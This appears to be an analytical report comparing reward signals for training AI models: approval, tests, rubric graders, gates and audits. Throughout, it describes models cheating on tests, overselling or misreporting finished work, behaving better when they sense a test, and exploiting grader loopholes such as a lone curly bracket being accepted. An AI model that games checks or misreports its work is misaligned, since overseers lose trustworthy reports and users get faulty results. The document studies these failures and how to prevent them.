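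These results are hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's experience. Anthropic had also tested Opus 4.5 for honesty and sycophancy, but he found that both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 behaved considerably worse in his work than he had expected from their system cards. He suggests this was partly because his tasks were unusual and partly because Anthropic had tuned its models to its own measures. He thinks commercial pressure to understate problems may also have contributed.

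He also argues that scores are hard to compare across models because misbehaviour is most common on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. A fixed set of tasks gets easier as models improve, so a newer model may score better on it and still behave as badly as its predecessor on tasks near its own limit. He reads the Mythos Preview system card as showing that the model cheated on about 20% of deliberately impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

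A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Anthropic found that this model mentioned that it might be in a test more often than other recent models did. An automated audit indicated the opposite, though Anthropic seemed confident that the audit was wrong. Anthropic still rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low. Recognising a test is different from trying to please a grader, but either could make a model behave better in tests than in everyday use.

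### Which cases involve human raters

| Case | Signal | Part played by people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Formed part of the reward |
| Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena | Public votes | Decided the ranking; part in training unknown |
| Goblins | Reward for a personality | Unknown; the fault appeared in an automatic score |
| Overselling by coding agents | Unknown | Unknown |
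| Cheating on unit tests | Automatic tests | None |

Only the GPT-4o update is known to have involved training on people's reactions. Many of the best-documented failures of recent models involve automated scoring instead. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes models that looked up test answers or extracted hidden test code. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 increasingly sided with its grader, which was also an automated program. These cases show that training can teach a model to satisfy whatever scores it, but they are not evidence that models learned to do so from people's mistakes.

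The most important unknown is what causes overselling, since at least three kinds of reward could produce it. A person who reads an agent's summary but not its logs may prefer a confident summary to an honest one, as in the CUDA example. A model grader may also score the confident summary higher, as Greenblatt's reviewers sometimes did. A unit test doesn't check the summary at all, so when models are trained on tests alone, whether they report honestly can depend on chance, as in the experiments of Feng and colleagues. Greenblatt suspects that the cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks, but he doesn't know how Anthropic graded them.

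### Lack of ability, real progress or better concealment

Many of these failures might be due to incompetence. A model that loses track of a long task may mistakenly report that it has finished. Greenblatt acknowledges that he often can't tell whether a failure was due to a lack of ability. In about 48% of the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the cause wasn't clear from the session.

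The main evidence against this view is that models often admitted the problem as soon as Greenblatt asked. A model that knows the script failed can say so. But asking "are there any issues?" suggests that there are, and Greenblatt reports that a request to look for issues once led a model to ask repeatedly where the problem was, when there wasn't one. A fairer test would put the same question to models that had completed their task and to models that hadn't. If both groups confessed equally often, the confessions would be weak evidence of what the models knew. The failed setup script is stronger evidence, because the errors were recorded before anyone asked.

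The problem may be shrinking, whether its cause is ability or training. Developers objected less often over time, Mythos Preview invented fewer tool results, and Greenblatt himself thinks a large reduction is likely. Companies also have a reason to fix overselling, because it annoys paying customers. Cheating on tests shows no clear trend. Rogero cites two comparisons that found more cheating in more capable models, except for the GPT models in one and the Claude models in the other, and a third that found less cheating in more capable models.

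Successful exploitation would also look like progress to anyone who judges models by the errors people notice. In the first filtering example, visible errors almost disappeared while hidden ones became slightly more common. Greenblatt's impression is that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, particularly where the work is hard to check.

Rogero describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat in training also became more deceptive in other ways. Training on human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who looked only at chats would have concluded that the problem was solved.

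This argument can't be used to dismiss every improvement, because then no evidence could count against it. It applies to complaints, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and A/B tests, which register only what people notice. It applies much less to a check that compares an agent's report with its logs, as Transluce's did, because a more persuasive report doesn't change the logs. If newer models overstated their work less by that measure, on the same tasks and at a difficulty that stretched each model equally, the improvement would probably be real. Transluce's sessions can't yet provide that comparison because they came from people who chose their own models and tasks. Transluce would like to see agents replay the same tasks to make the comparison possible.

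## Choosing between approval, verifiable outcomes and mixed rewards

Developers usually have to choose among rewards that each measure only part of what they want, because few tasks produce records as hard to dispute as a coding agent's logs.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, compares rewards for coding agents by three standards. A reward should be practical to compute for every training output, measure what the user wants, and stay accurate while a model trains against it. The team argues that most rewards meet only two of these standards. Tests are practical to run on every output and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what users want. Model graders are also practical at that scale and cover more, but models learn to exploit them. Expert review is accurate and hard to exploit but too expensive to use on every output.

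| Signal | What it covers | What it misses | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Anything the rater notices and cares about | Errors beyond the rater's time or knowledge | Low for users' clicks, high for experts | Convincing errors |
| Verifiable reward | Results a program can check | Everything outside the check | Low per output once the check exists | Outputs that pass without doing the task |
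| Rubric with a model grader | Criteria on a list | Faults nobody listed | Low to moderate | Padding, and credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet |
| Delayed feedback | Consequences the rater can see | Later or hidden consequences | Time, or a realistic simulation | Luck, or a wrong simulation |

### What a test leaves out

A verifiable reward removes the rater's judgment from training, but someone still has to decide what to check. Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and tests it on three lists, each with five whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100. A model writes a function that sorts the numbers but drops repeats, so 4, 2, 4 becomes 2, 4. Only about 10% of such lists contain a repeat, so the faulty function passes all three tests 74% of the time. It would pass 20 tests 13% of the time, and 100 tests about once in 26,000 attempts.

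More tests don't help if they check the wrong thing. For a function that should sort a list of numbers, a test that only checks whether the output is in order will accept one that always returns an empty list. A sound test also checks that each number appears as often in the output as in the input. These two conditions define a correctly sorted list, so a test can check them on any input without knowing the answer in advance.

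Few tasks are defined so completely. The Qwen Team built its training tasks from real changes to software projects on GitHub. Some of the tests had nothing to do with the request, and others expected the original programmer's spelling mistakes. A correct solution can fail tests like these, and training then penalises the model for it. The team used a model to filter out tasks with unclear requests or mismatched tests.

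Models can also pass valid tests by cheating, such as by finding the original fix online. So the team monitored the commands, files and network requests in each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious attempts. The table averages results on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems.

| Attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
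| Passed, with nothing suspicious | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who counted only passes would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. But the team used the same monitor to train the model and to measure the improvement, so the model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise. To reduce this risk, the team used an AI reviewer to look for new shortcuts during training and added any it found to the monitor's list.

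### Correct answers that people struggle to check

Rewarding only the right final answer also does not reward a clear explanation. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but it wrote longer solutions, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

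To keep solutions easy to check, the team trained the model, called the prover, against a much smaller model called the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computation in pretraining. Every problem had a known answer, and each round had three steps:

1. The team trained a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The training solutions came from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
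2. They trained the prover to play two roles, depending on its instructions. As a "helpful" prover, it earned most for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned most for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. They added the new solutions to the next verifier's training data, so that a trick that had fooled one verifier would be less likely to fool the next.

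Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of all the solutions in its batch. The helpful prover's reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if the answer is correct and } V' > 0 \\ -V' & \text{if the answer is wrong and } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

For the sneaky prover, the team swapped "correct" and "wrong" in the reward rule. Among wrong answers with above-average scores, the helpful prover was penalized more for the more convincing ones, whereas training on approval alone rewards wrong answers more when they are more convincing.

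The human test used 75 contractors and 15,983 judgments. Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, until they did as well as they did on the original model's solutions. However, OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy on the maths problems only about half as much as training on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the original study's accuracies as 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training.

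Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of the usual size, and solutions became hard for people to judge when it was as large as the prover. The sneaky prover also seemed to get better at fooling people, but the evidence is a pilot with only ten contractors and a flawed design. The main study used only simple maths problems and a strict time limit, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a long program or a medical argument.

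Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and another to explain it. Kim and Lee tried this with Llama 2 7B. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation may also not reflect how the solver reached its answer, even if it helps someone check that answer.

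### Rubrics and the models that apply them

Most questions have no single final answer that a program can check. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and have a model grader decide which ones an answer meets. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

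$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Grading with a rubric can fail because the grader applies the rubric wrongly or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

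With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. The researchers also counted how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the grader had started crediting since the previous checkpoint.

| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 39% at first, 65% later | 15–21% throughout |
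| Science questions | 63% at first, 75% later | 19–28% throughout |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. The table's figures cover only new credits, so they aren't directly comparable, but the 10% figure suggests that a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers can be misleading. Both graders often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely covered the right topic. The better grader made about one seventh as many of these mistakes.

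However, a better grader didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it followed the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

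A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% rewarded them for being accurate or avoiding faults. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change this balance to see whether quality recovered, and they trained only once in each setting. Their panel also consisted of models, which may miss the same problems as the graders.

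### Predicting which loophole training will find

Some graders accept answers that no person would. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested model graders that compare a maths answer with the correct one. One grader accepted a single curly bracket as correct on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. The researchers wanted to predict which of these loopholes a model would exploit first.

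They expected this to depend on how often the model already produces a pattern and how often the grader wrongly accepts it. They call the product of the two the pattern's exposure. With $N$ answers in each training step, the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers is

$$N \times P(\text{pattern}) \times P(\text{grader accepts pattern})$$

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. If 2% use pattern A and the grader accepts 60% of those, A receives about 3.1 rewards per step. If 1% use pattern B and the grader accepts 90% of those, B receives about 2.3. The model should learn to exploit A first, even though B is more likely to fool the grader.

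In the main experiment, 12 of 36 training runs led to exploitation. The first pattern the model exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate from the grader in only six. In some runs, the model later switched to a pattern that the grader accepted more often. This resembles the filtering examples, where the kind of output with the highest approval rate eventually becomes the most common.

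Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. If a loophole produces the only accepted answer out of eight, that answer gets a normalised advantage of about 2.5. If the grader accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer gets about 0.5. Training therefore reinforces loopholes most strongly on problems where the model has few other ways to earn a reward.

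Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the training data because their 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never produced them on its own. Without the planted patterns, they saw no exploitation in 300 steps. Nobody has tested the formula on human raters, but developers could estimate both of its factors for them before training. Experts would sort a sample of the model's mistakes by kind and count each kind, and ordinary raters would then judge examples of each. The kinds that are both common and convincing should be fixed first.

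### Feedback after the consequences

Raters may judge advice better once they know how it turned out. In the *RLHS* shopping experiments, some assistants learned from feedback given only after a simulation showed whether the purchase met the customer's needs. Such an assistant can still influence what the customer expects and buys, but it can't change whether the product has the right features.

The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so overpaying reduced the score. When Llama 2 7B trained on feedback given before the outcome, satisfaction rose throughout training, but the average value fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. When the feedback came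 after the outcome, satisfaction and value both rose. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

The shop was an unusually easy case because the researchers knew exactly what every product offered. Nobody has such complete information about the effects of a medical treatment or a career change. If the simulation is wrong, training can favour bad advice even though the assistant has no influence over the error. Waiting for real outcomes avoids that problem but takes longer, and luck can make good advice look bad.

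People who use a model's work can naturally give some delayed feedback on it. The Qwen Team collected conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at its company, and another model labelled the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral. After the opening requests, 20% of replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because engineers usually moved on without comment when the work was good.

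The team trained one model to imitate all the assistant's work in these conversations, and another to favour the work the engineers liked and avoid the work they rejected. The second solved 59.8% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for the first. The engineers' reactions therefore helped on tasks where tests could confirm the improvement. But the engineers were experienced and working on their own code, so they had more reason and ability to notice mistakes than most of the users whose thumbs-up ratings contributed to the GPT-4o update.

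### Combining signals

Developers can add reward signals together, but then a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A gate prevents this by giving no reward to an output that fails an essential check. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a gate when the task is to make a program faster. Its reward is $c \cdot v$, where $c$ is 1 if the outputs are correct and $v$ is 1 if the program beats a reference speed, so a fast program with wrong outputs gets no reward.

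Developers can also gate approval instead of speed, so that an answer earns reward for approval only if it passes a check. In the earlier filtering example, raters approved 80% of correct answers and 98% of hidden errors. If the check lets through only 10% of hidden errors, their average reward falls to 0.098, well below the 0.8 for correct answers. Errors that the check never catches still earn 0.98, though, so heavy training would eventually favour them. The gate makes hidden errors rarer at first, but developers still have to look for the ones that get through.

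Rewarding approval only when an answer passes a correctness check can also have side effects. Kirchner and colleagues tested a version of their game in which the helpful prover earned the verifier's score only for correct answers and the sneaky prover only for wrong ones. The two provers soon developed different styles, so the verifier could probably tell them apart without learning to find mistakes. Ordinary training has no sneaky prover, but a reward model could learn a similar shortcut if right and wrong answers in its training data differ in style.

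Experts can't review every output, but they can audit those that earned the highest rewards, where successful exploitation of the reward is most likely to appear. If 2% of those outputs contain a serious hidden error and experts always recognise it, an audit of 100 has an 87% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance is 63%. The auditors shouldn't see the original ratings, which might influence them. When they find an error, the developer can correct that output's reward and look for similar cases in the rest of the data.

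Collecting new ratings during training can reveal flaws in the reward model, but not errors in the raters' judgment. In prover-verifier training, each new verifier instead learns from solutions whose correctness the team already knows. To get the same benefit on open-ended tasks, developers need experts to judge the current model's outputs, especially those that ordinary raters like.

Limiting optimisation reduces the harm from the remaining errors. Developers can increase the penalty for moving away from the starting model, or stop training early, but they need to know when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, the grader's scores peaked at or near the end of training, while the panel's peaked much earlier, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have continued too long.

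The researchers found a warning sign that is easier to compute than the panel's scores. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write the same answers with and without the rubric. In all four main runs, the likelihood without the rubric, relative to the likelihood with it, peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores. But this measure can't be used to detect problems the rubric doesn't cover. With the stronger grader, it kept improving to the end of training, even though judges who ignored the rubric preferred the original model.

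### Three tasks

The right mixture depends on which parts of a task a program can check, which need an expert, and which are up to the user. The table lists a suggested mixture for each of three tasks.

| Task | Essential checks | Reward for outputs that pass | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting function | Order and contents, on many random lists | Speed and readability | Programmers read the highest-scoring programs |
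| Medical summary | Claims match the record, and no critical fact is missing | Doctors' ratings of clarity and usefulness | Specialists compare highly rated summaries with the full record |
| Research proposal | Sources support the claims, and calculations are right | Experts' comparisons, with light training | Other experts, and small pilot studies |

Tests can check almost every aspect of the sorting function's correctness. They should include empty lists, repeated numbers and lists that the model has never seen, so it can't pass by memorising answers. Speed should count only if the function passes, and a convincing explanation should earn nothing if it fails. If people will maintain the code, programmers can then rate how easy it is to read, or a small verifier can reward code that it can check.

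A medical summary is harder to check because it can mislead through both false claims and omissions. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts from a patient's record and one point for making no false claims. A summary with six of the facts and no false claims scores 7 out of 10. One with all nine facts and an invented allergy scores 9, so training favours the summary with the false claim. An invented allergy should disqualify a summary, and so should leaving out something critical, such as a drug the patient must not take.

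A model grader could compare each claim in a summary with the patient's record, and specialists could audit its results. The doctors who use the summaries are good judges of length and order, but in a busy clinic they may not notice what is missing. Corrections they make after reading the full record are more informative than their immediate ratings. The patient's recovery is a poor reward for the summary because it depends on so much else.

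Research proposals are the hardest to check. Their results may take years, and a good experiment can fail to find anything. A program can verify some of the calculations, and a model with access to the cited papers can check whether they support the claims, but neither check shows that the idea is worth pursuing. A rubric that rewards a proposal for mentioning controls, risks and alternatives could teach a model to mention them without designing a better study. Goel and colleagues, whose 2025 work on training "AI co-scientists" with rubrics is cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, raised the concern that gains measured by a model's own grading may not carry over to stronger evaluators.

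Experts from several fields should compare proposals, with a critic model pointing out possible flaws. An opponent could also argue against each proposal, though debate has worked best where judges could check the evidence. Where possible, developers could run small pilot studies on a random selection of highly rated proposals, because a persuasive proposal can still fail in practice. But pilots favour ideas that produce results quickly, so their results shouldn't be the only basis for the reward. Because there is so little to confirm the experts' judgment, developers have good reason to train lightly and keep comparing the trained model's proposals with the original model's.

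### When approval is the right target

For some tasks, the goal is to give people what they like. If someone asks for a warmer wedding toast or a less formal email, no expert knows better than they do whether the result is warm or informal enough. If a developer rewarded the number of jokes or the sentence length instead, the model would learn to optimize those measures and the user would be worse off. The same applies to how much detail someone wants, how bluntly they want criticism and which of several good designs they prefer.

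Human judgment also has a different role when people have the authority to decide. Suppose a town asks residents which of two plans for a park they prefer. An expert may know which plan costs less or would lead to more flooding, but that doesn't entitle the expert to decide how much residents should value a playground over a garden. Using a model grader with a detailed rubric would leave that value judgment to whoever wrote the rubric.

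Approval can mislead even when the goal is to match people's preferences. People can prefer a plan because the model described it falsely, and the majority view of paid raters may differ from an individual user's taste. Developers can check the factual claims first, then ask the people whose preferences matter, and ask them again after they have lived with the result. For example, if a patient is choosing between two treatments, experts should check the risk estimates, but the patient should decide how to weigh a longer life against more time in hospital.
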